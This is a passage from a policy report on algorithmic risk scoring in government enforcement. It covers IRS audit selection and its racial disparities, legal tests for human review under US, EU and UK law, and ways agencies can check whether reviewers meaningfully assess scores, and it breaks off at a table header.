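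The gap reverses because the two kinds of model select different people. Some claimants have substantial business income but hide so much of it that they appear poor enough for the EITC. They owe the most, but overclaimed credits are only part of the debt, so a model based only on credits ranks them too low. Non-Black claimants were about two and a half times as likely as Black claimants to be among the worst 5% of those underreporting business income.

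Mistakes about children, by contrast, lead directly to large overpaid credits. About 27% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependent, compared with 16% of others. Elzayn and colleagues did not study why, but they point to a rule that stops people from claiming an unmarried partner's children, even if they live with the children and help support them. Black Americans have lower marriage rates, so the rule probably affects them more often.

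In the simulations, the credit model did not flag the larger evaders, and reviewing the returns it did flag would not have exposed the problem. Of the returns it chose, 89% contained some underreported tax, compared with 90% of those chosen by the broader model, so an official would have found nearly all the flags justified in either case. However, the underreported amounts averaged $5,952 per return for the credit model and $10,164 for the broader one.

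The choice of what to predict accounts for only part of the gap. Even with perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, the IRS would have audited Black claimants at a rate 1.1 percentage points higher than others, but the actual difference was almost 2 points. Prediction errors may explain some of the rest. For instance, the IRS uses birth records to check who may claim a child, and these records are more likely to lack the father's details for children on Black taxpayers' returns. The IRS also keeps its selection methods confidential, so the simulations only approximate them, although they used largely the same data.

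The IRS had a practical reason to look for overclaimed credits. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the agency about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, which auditors mostly check by mail. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the broader model would find more than enough extra tax to cover the extra cost. But examiners' time is limited, so the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns, at least at first.

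### What the IRS has changed

In a September 2023 letter to the Senate, the IRS (2023) said that its own continuing work had validated the main findings and that it had begun to change how it chose EITC cases. The following year, KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates* reported that the commissioner said the agency had dramatically cut the number of these audits.

TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) reports that the IRS introduced a new scoring model within its existing selection system for returns it processed from 2024. The IRS also planned two trials of machine learning. One would compare a model with the existing system at finding ineligible claims of all kinds. The other, which began in August 2024, tests a model that flags doubtful business expenses on returns that claim the EITC or similar credits. Auditors follow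 up on the flagged returns by mail, so the trial may also show whether the IRS can check business returns more cheaply.

The agency also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in many of the parents' identification numbers missing from its data on children, mostly those of mothers. Fathers' numbers are still often missing, more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers.

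EITC audits account for 78% of the racial gap in audit rates, according to an academic study that GAO cites. If the IRS halved these audits across the board, the overall gap would shrink by roughly 40%. But Black claimants would still be about three times as likely to be audited as other claimants, because the IRS would still select returns the same way, which only the new models and better data can change.

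It is not yet clear whether the IRS's new methods have reduced the racial gap in audits. In May 2025, TIGTA found that the IRS had no results and had not set measurable goals for reducing the gap. GAO had made six recommendations, including that the agency calculate a no-change rate that excludes people who did not reply. All six were still open when the IRS gave updates in January 2025. Some of the risk scores in the main selection system had not changed since 2001. The IRS does not seem to have published an estimate of the gap under its new methods.

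### Fewer staff and shorter lists

Since then, the IRS has lost many of the people who carry out audits. TIGTA reports that the agency's staff shrank by 28% between January 2025 and January 2026, even after some new hiring. About a third of its revenue agents (3,864) and a similar share of its tax examiners (5,001) left, according to Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*. These losses followed heavy hiring in 2024. Heckman (2026), in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*, reports that TIGTA considers total staffing now in line with historical levels, but says the cuts happened rapidly and many experienced employees left.

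Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026) gives TIGTA's figures for the staff who audit returns and collect unpaid tax, and for the number of audits they started. Fiscal years end in September.

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Audits begun, individuals above $400,000 | 35,000 | 58,000 | 43,000 |
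| Audits begun, partnerships | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |

The number of audit and collection staff had fallen further, to 17,517, by 10 January 2026. The division for small businesses and the self-employed opened no new audits from March 2025 to the end of the fiscal year because it did not know what resources it would have. Taxgirl reports that audits begun on individuals fell by 30% in fiscal 2025, although the separate counts for people with incomes above and below $400,000 imply a drop of about 21%.

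The cuts cannot explain all of this. Audits of partnerships fell most steeply in fiscal 2024, when staff numbers were rising, and TIGTA also blames a reorganisation, staff transfers and delays in training. The link is stronger for audits of individuals, which fell in the same year as the cuts, and TIGTA named the cuts as a contributing cause, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*.

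Revenue is a poor guide to how many breaches the IRS now misses. Audits brought in 35% less in fiscal 2025, a drop of $3.5 billion, but Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* reports that, according to Treasury officials, enforcement revenue rose 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026. In fiscal 2025, 87% of enforcement revenue came from collecting tax that the IRS already knew people owed. By contrast, the IRS projects that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion on time for 2022, and it attributes 77% of that to returns that reported too little. The agency could therefore collect more money while missing more evasion.

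The same cuts affect the agency's risk scores. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one official's view that the IRS might not use a model for prioritising returns because it might no longer have the staff to audit them. In that case, the model would send no returns to a reviewer, whether its scores were right or wrong.

Officials who know the models well also expect the selective labels problem to get worse. They told GAO that fewer audits will produce fewer known outcomes, so the IRS may not have enough data to train new models reliably or to update old ones when a change in tax law alters how people behave. The research unit that supports much of this work has already lost 63 employees who had spent at least part of their time on AI.

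Other effects are plausible but harder to document. Suppose cuts reduced the invented regulator's visits from 500 to 365, a fall of 27%, which is about the proportion of audit and collection staff the IRS lost in fiscal 2025. If the regulator kept visiting the firms with the highest scores, it might find 160 of the 200 breaches it used to find. Its hit rate would rise from 40% to 44%, so a manager who judged the programme by that rate would think it had improved, even though the number of missed breaches would have risen from 400 to 440.

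Random visits also become harder to defend when a regulator can make fewer visits. Each one replaces a visit to the lowest-ranked firm on the list, and that firm is more likely to be in breach when the list is shorter. The regulator might also follow up fewer complaints, one of its few other ways to learn of a breach at an unflagged firm. No published figures seem to show whether the IRS has cut its random audits or its work on tips from the public.

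Inspectors may lose skills too. If they visit only flagged firms, they get little practice at recognising trouble elsewhere, and new recruits get none. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) argues that fraud examiners tend to favour familiar patterns, but does not measure how much this matters. The loss of experienced IRS staff could make the problem worse, because they are the most likely to remember cases that the current models do not target.

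Scarcity can also change how unevenly an agency treats different groups. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) show mathematically that when an agency works strictly down a ranked list, the ratio between two groups' chances of selection can grow without limit as resources shrink. They write about scarce public services such as housing, but the same reasoning applies to inspections. Suppose a northern and a southern region each have 5,000 firms, and the 500 highest-scoring firms include 300 from the north and 200 from the south. If the agency makes 500 visits, a northern firm is one and a half times as likely as a southern one to get a visit. If the top 100 firms include 90 from the north and 10 from the south, cutting the programme to 100 visits makes a northern firm nine times as likely to get one, although the tool has not changed and inspectors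 visit fewer firms in both regions.

This outcome depends on who is at the very top of the list, so it does not show that cuts at the IRS have widened the racial gap. The available figures also do not show whether the agency is returning to targets that are cheaper to audit. In fiscal 2025, the extra tax that auditors proposed after mail audits rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion, while the amount from face-to-face audits of individuals and businesses was well below its 2023 level. One would expect this if a short-staffed agency relied more on the audits that take the least time. But mail audits cover many issues besides the EITC, and auditors may have proposed more tax without opening more of these audits.

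## Human review as a legal safeguard and as an exemption

Some laws require a person to review an algorithm's output before an agency acts on it. Others exempt an algorithm from stricter rules if a person makes the final decision. An agency that says its staff review every score may be describing a protection for the public, claiming an exemption for itself, or both.

The exemption gives agencies a reason to keep human review cheap. Suppose a regulator has to test a scoring tool, monitor its errors and offer appeals unless an official makes each decision. Paying an official to approve each score in ten seconds could cost less than meeting those requirements. Whether the regulator can avoid the requirements this way depends on how the law defines the official's role and whether anyone checks that the official performs it.

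### The "principal basis" test

The main US rules for federal agencies are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget known as M-25-21. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on things such as rights or safety. Effects on both individuals and firms count.

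An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it first and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team has to review. It must also monitor the results, train the staff who use the tool, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human reviewer. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the tool.

The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including enforcing trade sanctions, detecting fraud against government services, and assessing the risk that individuals pose in law enforcement. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing why a tool does not meet the definition. Systems that only follow rules written by people do not count as AI. A model trained on past inspections could therefore be high-impact, while a simple points system that produced much the same list of firms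 would fall outside the memorandum.

Under M-25-21, AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so a reviewer's presence does not exempt a tool. But according to a footnote, AI can contribute to a high-impact process without its output being a principal basis for the decision. The memorandum does not specify how much influence makes an output a principal basis. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, which discusses the same phrase in the Biden administration's earlier memorandum, argues that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor, not the predominant one.

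In regulatory enforcement, whether a flag is a principal basis for a decision may depend on which decision is meant. A flag can be the main reason for inspecting a restaurant but play no part in the fine, which depends on what the inspector finds in the kitchen. If the relevant decision is the inspection, the flag is clearly a principal basis for it, and the remaining question is whether an inspection has a significant effect. A year-long tax audit probably does, but a half-hour visit may not.

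### What Homeland Security exempted

FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counts 51 high-impact uses among the active tools in the inventory that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published in January 2026. DHS labeled another 46 "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", in most cases because the AI supported a decision without being a principal basis for it. According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), DHS classed 35 of its 86 law-enforcement uses as high-impact.

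| Tool | What it does | How DHS classed it | DHS's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance towers | Detect people, vehicles and animals near the border and alert agents | Not high-impact | The AI only signals that something is there |
| ELITE | Extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants to create leads | Presumed high-impact, determined not | It produces only addresses, and officers check them |
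| Consular Consolidated Database | Searches visa applicants' data, using facial recognition to detect fraud | High-impact, then downgraded in July 2026 | It works as an advanced search |
| Hurricane Score | Predicts whether someone will abscond | High-impact, then retired by July 2026 | None needed |

Of the four tools, only the Hurricane Score is a risk score in the sense used here. DHS accepted that it was high-impact, so the department did not use the human-review argument for every tool. Agencies could still use the argument in regulatory enforcement, where officials also check flags before they act.

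Froude quotes DHS's explanation that the towers' AI "merely alerts" agents when something it has learned to recognise appears. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where DHS sends them. DHS's case is stronger for the towers than it would be for a risk score, because an agent can usually see from the image whether the tower has detected a person, while a prediction of tax evasion is harder to check. But checking the image does not help with people the tower missed, and DHS still sends agents because of an alert. If sending them counts as a decision, the alert seems to be a principal basis for it.

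The exemption predates the current administration. Just Security reported in early 2025 that DHS had already exempted a border-detection system of this kind because an agent reviewed its output.

### The ELITE app

ELITE, made by the software company Palantir, helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people to arrest. In its inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, DHS says the app is not high-impact because its outputs are limited to addresses in a standard format, and officers review and validate them before deciding what to do. DHS adds that officers base enforcement decisions on a full investigation.

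*From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) compares the department's description of ELITE with internal ICE materials that the news site 404 Media had seen. According to those materials, the app can fill a map with possible deportation targets, compile a file on each person and show a confidence level for the address. That is more than copying addresses from warrants, which an officer could check against the original documents. Later reporting and officers' sworn testimony indicate that ICE also used ELITE to find "target rich" areas.

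Some of the testimony comes from a lawsuit in Oregon. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes a federal judge's opinion of 27 February 2026. The judge found that officers had watched apartment complexes before dawn, scanned number plates and stopped vehicles, and concluded that ICE had probably made unlawful arrests without warrants. The judge did not decide whether DHS had classified the app correctly.

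One officer's evidence supports the department's claim that staff do not simply trust the app. The Daily Beast's *ICE agents bare surveillance tech use in deportation frenzy* quotes an officer, apparently speaking about ELITE, who testified that it could be 100% confident in an address and still be wrong. "You still do your checks," the officer said. The testimony is also consistent with the critics' account, because an officer can check every address carefully after the map has determined which neighbourhood to visit.

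Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues find no public information on how accurate ELITE is, how ICE trains officers to use it or what safeguards apply to their review. M-25-21 would require DHS to test, monitor and provide training for a high-impact tool. DHS relied on officers' review to exempt ELITE from these duties, but meeting them could have shown whether the review works.

An AI output can influence a decision without being its principal basis, so Froude's argument that nobody can unsee an output does not settle the question. In the European Commission's hiring experiment, for example, the AI influenced only a small share of choices. Judging whether ELITE's outputs are a principal basis would require knowing how often officers reject its leads and where they would have gone without it, but DHS's entry includes neither.

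A different American law relies on the affected person to catch mistakes, since people know their own address better than any reviewer does. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues explain that if ELITE counts as a "matching program" under federal privacy law, ICE must notify people and let them verify their data before acting against them. But the public record does not show whether the law covers ELITE, and ICE might object that a warning would give people time to leave.

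### Who checks the exemptions

M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination and waiver, with reasons. DHS has not always done so. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the border agency downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted what it had published about managing the app's risks. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

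Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer can also waive the requirements for a high-impact tool, but has to justify each waiver in writing, report it to the White House within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid. A revised DHS directive, in effect since September 2026, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes critics who object that no independent office has to review these waivers. The directive does require them to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the limits in M-25-21 should still apply.

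People affected by a tool can do little about a wrong classification, because M-25-21 creates no rights for the public. Enforcement depends mainly on the Office of Management and Budget.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals an enforceable right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and national or EU laws that include suitable safeguards. The regulation's preamble mentions tax evasion and fraud as areas where governments may pass such laws. Because the GDPR protects only individuals, a sole trader could rely on Article 22 but a limited company could not.

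Under Article 22 of the GDPR, human review is both a safeguard and an exemption. If an organisation makes a fully automated decision under the contract or consent exception, the person affected can demand human intervention. But Article 22 does not apply if a human was already involved in the decision. To prevent abuse of this exemption, European data protection authorities endorsed guidelines in 2018 under which the review must be more than a token gesture and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

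In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding Article 22. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it described the method only in general terms because the details were a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

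The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The referring German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

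The ruling is most relevant to a regulator that buys scores from a contractor or gets them from another agency. If its staff follow almost every score, a reviewer's signature alone may not keep the score outside Article 22. The ruling is less clearly relevant when one agency both calculates the score and makes the decision, because the affected person can ask that agency for the explanation. A court would also have to decide whether being selected for an audit affects someone as seriously as being refused a loan. The judges also did not say how often a bank must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it.

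The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reported that they were still under negotiation.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names and describes as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

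Awareness of automation bias does not help an official who has no time to read the files. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for making providers responsible for awareness while doing too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A separate article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court might decide that support includes enough time, but the Act does not specify an amount.

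The Act has its own exemption for AI that does not materially influence decisions, such as a tool that only prepares material for a human assessment, but the exemption never applies to a tool that profiles individuals. A program that reformats addresses might be exempt, but one that scores a person's risk in one of the Act's high-risk areas would not be. The Act is much stricter here than M-25-21, under which officials can argue that even a personal risk score is not a principal basis for a decision.

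Many regulators' tools may fall outside the Act's list of high-risk areas. The list includes law enforcement, but that mainly means criminal offences. According to the Act's preamble, tools for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities do not belong in that category. A model that ranks restaurants for hygiene inspections does not obviously fit any category on the list either.

Article 14 does not apply yet, even to tools on the list. Its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028.

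### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the organisation relied on profiling to reach the decision. An official who relies heavily on a risk score is therefore less likely to count as meaningfully involved. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, defining which kinds of involvement are meaningful.

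The Act made it clearer that token review does not count as human involvement, but it reduced the consequences of lacking meaningful review. Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. An agency whose reviewers only rubber-stamp scores might therefore have to add these safeguards rather than stop using the tool. In its complaint about the Home Office's IPIC tool, Privacy International asks the regulator to decide whether caseworkers' review is meaningful.

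Courts could also deal with automation bias through judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully. When Parliament gives an official discretion, the official must exercise it and cannot follow a rigid rule or let someone else decide. Officials must also take reasonable steps to get the information they need. A reviewer who approves a flag without opening the file could breach both duties.

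A decision is harder to challenge when the reviewer read the file but trusted the score too much. The reviewer did exercise discretion, and judges do not normally overturn a decision just because they would have weighed the evidence differently. The claimant might argue that the reviewer had a closed mind, which is unlawful, but automation bias will often look more like a leaning, which courts allow. English courts do not yet seem to have overturned a decision because of automation bias.

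The closest precedent is a 2020 case in which Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition. Officers checked each match before approaching anyone. The Court of Appeal recognised this as an important safeguard but still ruled against the force, partly because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges added that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying faces. DHS, by contrast, used human review to exempt ELITE from testing requirements.

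### Does required review legitimise bad tools?

Ben Green, who ran the experiments with Chen on loans and pretrial detention, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that the policies rely on people to correct algorithms' mistakes, although the evidence suggests people mostly cannot. The promise of oversight nevertheless reassures the public and makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line official who approved the output.

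The child protection studies weaken the claim that people cannot correct mistakes, because call workers in Allegheny County compensated for many of the flags that a fault had hidden. But those workers had a kind of information that many reviewers of regulatory flags would lack.

The claim that oversight helps agencies adopt flawed tools is harder to test. ELITE shows that promising human review can exempt a tool from safety requirements, but not that ICE would have given up the app without the exemption. In May 2025, ICE began using Mobile Fortify, a facial-recognition app that DHS did class as high-impact. FedScoop found that by January 2026 the agency had not finished the impact assessment or set up an appeal process. ICE might likewise have used ELITE without first meeting the requirements.

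In the study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), Karanicolas, like Green, doubts that human review is always meaningful. Karanicolas also points out that agencies lack clear performance standards and working definitions of terms such as "fair" and "explainable". Without a standard, no one can say that a reviewer has failed. Karanicolas wants agencies to publish their risk assessments, give the public a real chance to influence policy and retire tools that do not work.

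These are the author's views, not ACUS's. But ACUS itself recommends that agencies tell people when an algorithm provided a meaningful basis for an action, which seems to be a lower threshold than "a principal basis". An agency that followed this recommendation might have to disclose a score's role even when it considered the tool exempt from the high-impact rules.

Agencies still have good reasons to keep human review. A reviewer can listen to an explanation that is not in the data, such as a restaurant owner's proof that the previous owner committed the violations. Somebody also has to be responsible for the decision, and without a reviewer every false positive would lead to action. Green, who does not argue for full automation, would require agencies to show evidence that a tool suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval before using it.

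The disagreement is about whether having a human reviewer should be enough to exempt a tool from other rules. Such an exemption is hard to justify without evidence of what the reviewer does. An agency that has this evidence should be able to produce it. Without it, the agency is asking the public to rely on an untested safeguard.

### Proving that a review was empty

A high approval rate alone would not prove that reviewers approved flags without checking them. Suppose two tax offices each approve 98 of every 100 flags, but auditors read every file in the first office and none in the second. If a software fault then replaced 20 of the 100 flags with obviously unsuitable cases, the first office would approve about 78 and the second would still approve 98. A court or regulator would need evidence of how reviewers responded when the tool's output changed or was wrong.

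ICE's decisions after it changed its detention tool in June 2017 suggest that officers relied on the tool's recommendations, but do not show whether they trusted the software or were obeying their managers. The reason may not matter to a court applying the SCHUFA test, which would ask how strongly officials drew on the score, or to an English judge, who would ask whether they had used their discretion. It would matter more under Article 14, because telling staff about automation bias does not help if they are following orders.

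Written instructions may be the strongest evidence that reviewers lacked a real choice, because no one has to work out what officials were thinking. If a manager prohibits overrides, as some did in Poland's job centres, reviewers have no authority to change the result. A form without a box for ending electronic monitoring is also evidence of this kind.

Computer logs can show whether the reviewer opened the file and for how long. If a regulator finds that reviewers never opened the file in 3,500 of 5,000 approvals, that is strong evidence against the system as a whole. For a claimant whose own log is missing, it implies a 70% chance that nobody looked, which is more likely than not, but a judge may still hesitate to decide one person's case on an average. A log of an open file also doesn't prove careful reading, because the reviewer may have been doing something else while it was open.

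If the override rate is so far below the tool's error rate that reviewers could have caught only a few of the errors, the review is a poor safeguard, even if they read every file and lacked the information to spot mistakes. A law that requires "meaningful" involvement could treat such a review as adequate because the reviewers made an effort, or as inadequate because they caught so few errors. The British Act does not specify which reading applies.

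Getting the evidence is particularly difficult in the United States. Courts presume that officials have done their jobs properly and rarely let claimants question them about how they reached a decision, unless there are strong signs of bad faith. Firms also usually have to wait for a final decision before they can sue. In 1980, the Supreme Court ruled that an oil company could not challenge the Federal Trade Commission's decision to start a case against it until the case ended. By the time a firm can go to court, the dispute may be about the violation, and the flag that led to the inspection may no longer matter.

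The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with data protection principles, which makes it harder to rely on a bare assurance. This helped drivers in the Amsterdam courts after Uber removed them from its app for alleged fraud. In 2021, a lower court accepted Uber's claim that its staff had reviewed the cases, but in April 2023 the appeal court found that the staff's part had been little more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not shown how qualified those employees were, and the drivers did not have to prove what the employees had been thinking.

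## Ways to make review count

To show that its reviews are more than a formality, an agency can change them in ways that make staff more likely to catch wrong scores or that measure how many they catch. Researchers have tested few of these changes on enforcement staff, so the case for them rests largely on experiments in other fields and on arithmetic.

### Judging the case before seeing the score

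A reviewer who sees the score before reading the file cannot easily tell how much it shaped their opinion. The agency could hide the score until the reviewer has read the file and recorded a provisional decision, which the software locks. The reviewer then sees the score and makes a final decision. Many experiments on AI advice, including *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), use this sequence.

A reviewer's first judgement, made before seeing the score, also helps show how much the score changes decisions, which an approval rate cannot. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreement alone does not distinguish people who relied on an AI from people who already held the same view. Suppose reviewers approve 95 of 100 flags after seeing the score. If they had approved 93 at first, the score probably changed little. If they had approved 60,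 it changed at least 35 decisions.

If an enforcement queue contains only flagged cases, the reviewer knows that each one has a high score before opening it. To prevent this, the agency would have to mix in unflagged cases. If these made up a quarter of the queue, staff would have a third more files to read, but they might occasionally find a breach that the tool had missed.

The evidence for having reviewers make their own judgement before seeing the score is mixed. In Douglas County, it kept child protection teams from simply adopting the score, but it did little to prevent mistakes that the teams shared with the tool. Two other ways of prompting people to think also had limits in *Engaging with AI* (2025). Asking people to state their own confidence did not significantly improve their use of AI advice. Reflective questions made them more critical, but they still tended to follow the AI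 when it was wrong.

*Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for British public bodies, draws on 35 systematic reviews. It discusses designs that force users to pay attention, but warns that the more a system does this, the less staff may like it. It also reports some evidence that people use algorithms more critically when they are accountable for their decisions.

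### Making it as easy to reject as to accept

Some tools, such as the Home Office's IPIC, require staff to give a reason only when they reject a recommendation. Agencies that use them could also require a reason for accepting one, though this could leave staff less time to read each case.

The hypothetical reviewer with 60 flags a day could read 30 files when each of four rejections took 15 minutes to write up. If the agency requires a two-minute note on every decision, the notes take two hours and the reviewer can read only 24 files. If it requires only a single tick to accept or reject, the reviewer can read 35. In this example, making rejection easier therefore works better than making acceptance harder, although managers learn less about why staff reject flags.

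Written reasons are also weaker evidence of independent thought than they appear. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to work through a statistical problem with an AI agent. At four points the analysts had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Their choices were not mistakes, but their explanations hid how much the agent had influenced them.

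An agency could ask instead for a fact that appears in the file but not in the tool's output, such as the date of the firm's last inspection. A reviewer who had not opened the file could not supply it, and a supervisor could check it in seconds. The agency could test whether equal effort changes decisions by giving the new screen to a random half of its reviewers and comparing the results.

### Planting known errors

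Reviewers may stop looking for errors if they rarely find any. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee AI may become harder and more expensive for organisations as the AI becomes more reliable. Planting errors gives reviewers more to find and lets managers reward them for the ones they catch.

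A regulator could take the file of a firm that inspectors had found compliant and whose documents clearly explained the suspicious figures. Staff would change the identifying details, attach a high score, put the file in the queue and remove it before anyone acted on it.

Suppose reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted errors. The detection rate is 30%, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.13

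Reviewers therefore probably catch between 17% and 43% of errors of this kind, which means they miss more than half. If they caught 22 of 50 the next year, the improvement could still be due to chance. Planting 200 errors would reduce the margin of error to about six percentage points. The figures are too rough to rank individuals, because a reviewer who catches three out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

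The agency should also plant sound flags, using firms where inspectors had confirmed a breach, to measure how often reviewers reject them. Suppose reviewers reject five of 50. They are then three times as likely to reject a wrong flag as a sound one, but if one real flag in ten is wrong, they would need to be nine times as likely for review to break even. Review would instead raise the number of wrong decisions per 1,000 flags from 100 to 160. The agency would do better to give reviewers more information before encouraging them to reject more flags.

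Reviewing the 100 planted cases at 12 minutes each would take 20 hours, plus the time to prepare them. The closest real example is the fault in Allegheny County's child protection tool, but it produced too few wrong flags to show how well staff caught them.

### A second opinion without the score

Planted errors test whether reviewers notice mistakes the agency already knows about. The agency could also measure how much the score influences ordinary decisions by having a second official judge a random sample of files without seeing the score or the first reviewer's decision.

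Suppose the first reviewers approved 190 of 200 sampled flags and the second official, working without scores, would have approved 140. If the officials are otherwise similar, seeing the score raised approvals by about 25 percentage points. The score may have alerted the first reviewers to real breaches, so this difference does not show that they deferred too much. To find out, the agency would have to inspect some of the firms on which the first and second reviews differed.

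The second official would need about 40 hours to read the 200 files, and more if the agency mixed in unflagged cases to disguise the sample. Agreement between the two officials would also be weaker evidence that they were right if both relied on the same outdated record as the tool. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a WebWire press release about research at MIT, describes a related problem, in which AI advice can make people's decisions worse if they do not realise that it repeats what they already know. For some files, the second official should therefore seek other information, for example by telephoning the firm.

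### Fewer cases per reviewer

Changes to the screen will not help a reviewer who has two minutes per file. *LAAF* (2026), which proposes a framework for holding organisations accountable for their use of AI, finds repeated warnings in earlier research that overloaded reviewers start approving outputs as a formality. It also notes that most independent evaluations of oversight have used simulated conditions.

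An agency can limit the number of cases each reviewer handles per day based on how long reviews take. If reading a file takes 12 minutes and one file in ten needs another 15 minutes to explain a rejection, the average is 13.5 minutes per case. One reviewer could then handle 33 cases in a 450-minute day, so 60 cases would require two reviewers.

If the agency cannot hire a second reviewer, it must either leave 27 flags without action or act on them without review. Leaving them would let some breaches go unaddressed, while acting on them would at least make it clear that nobody had checked. A limit also does not guarantee careful reading, since a reviewer might accept all 33 flags in the first hour. The agency would have to plant errors to find out whether the extra time had helped.

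### Inspections chosen at random

None of these changes helps with a firm that the tool never flagged. To catch breaches at those firms, the agency has to inspect some of them at random. The invented regulator found about 18 fewer breaches a year when it moved 50 of its 500 visits to random inspections. The IRS's random research audits are the best evidence that this works, because they allowed Elzayn and colleagues to estimate what the IRS's usual selection was missing.

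Inspectors could also visit a second random sample, drawn from the firms whose flags reviewers rejected. Suppose reviewers rejected 100 flags, and inspectors visit 30 of those firms and find breaches at 12, or 40%. If inspectors also find breaches at 40% of the firms whose flags reviewers accepted, reviewers do not seem to be telling good flags from bad ones. With only 30 visits, however, the true breach rate among the rejected flags could be from about 25% to 58%.

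Inspectors should not be able to swap a randomly chosen firm for one they prefer, and ideally they should not know which visits are random. Inspectors in Senegal neglected audits that someone else had selected. Random inspections also burden firms that have done nothing suspicious. This burden is easier to justify for a half-hour kitchen visit than for a year-long audit, so a tax authority might start by checking the firm's records and go further only if it finds a problem.

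### Explanations can persuade without informing

Officials who checked Dutch childcare benefit claims did not know why the model had flagged a claim. Showing reviewers the reasons seems likely to help, but a written explanation can also persuade them to accept a mistake.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Harvard Business School and the University of Washington, tested this with 228 people, 72 of them experts and the rest students or recent graduates. They screened entries from a set of 48 submitted to a competition for health projects, with two and a half minutes to pass or reject each one. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI advice, a recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or the recommendation with written reasons.

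| GPT-4's recommendation | Agreement without seeing it | Agreement with recommendation only | Agreement with recommendation and reasons |
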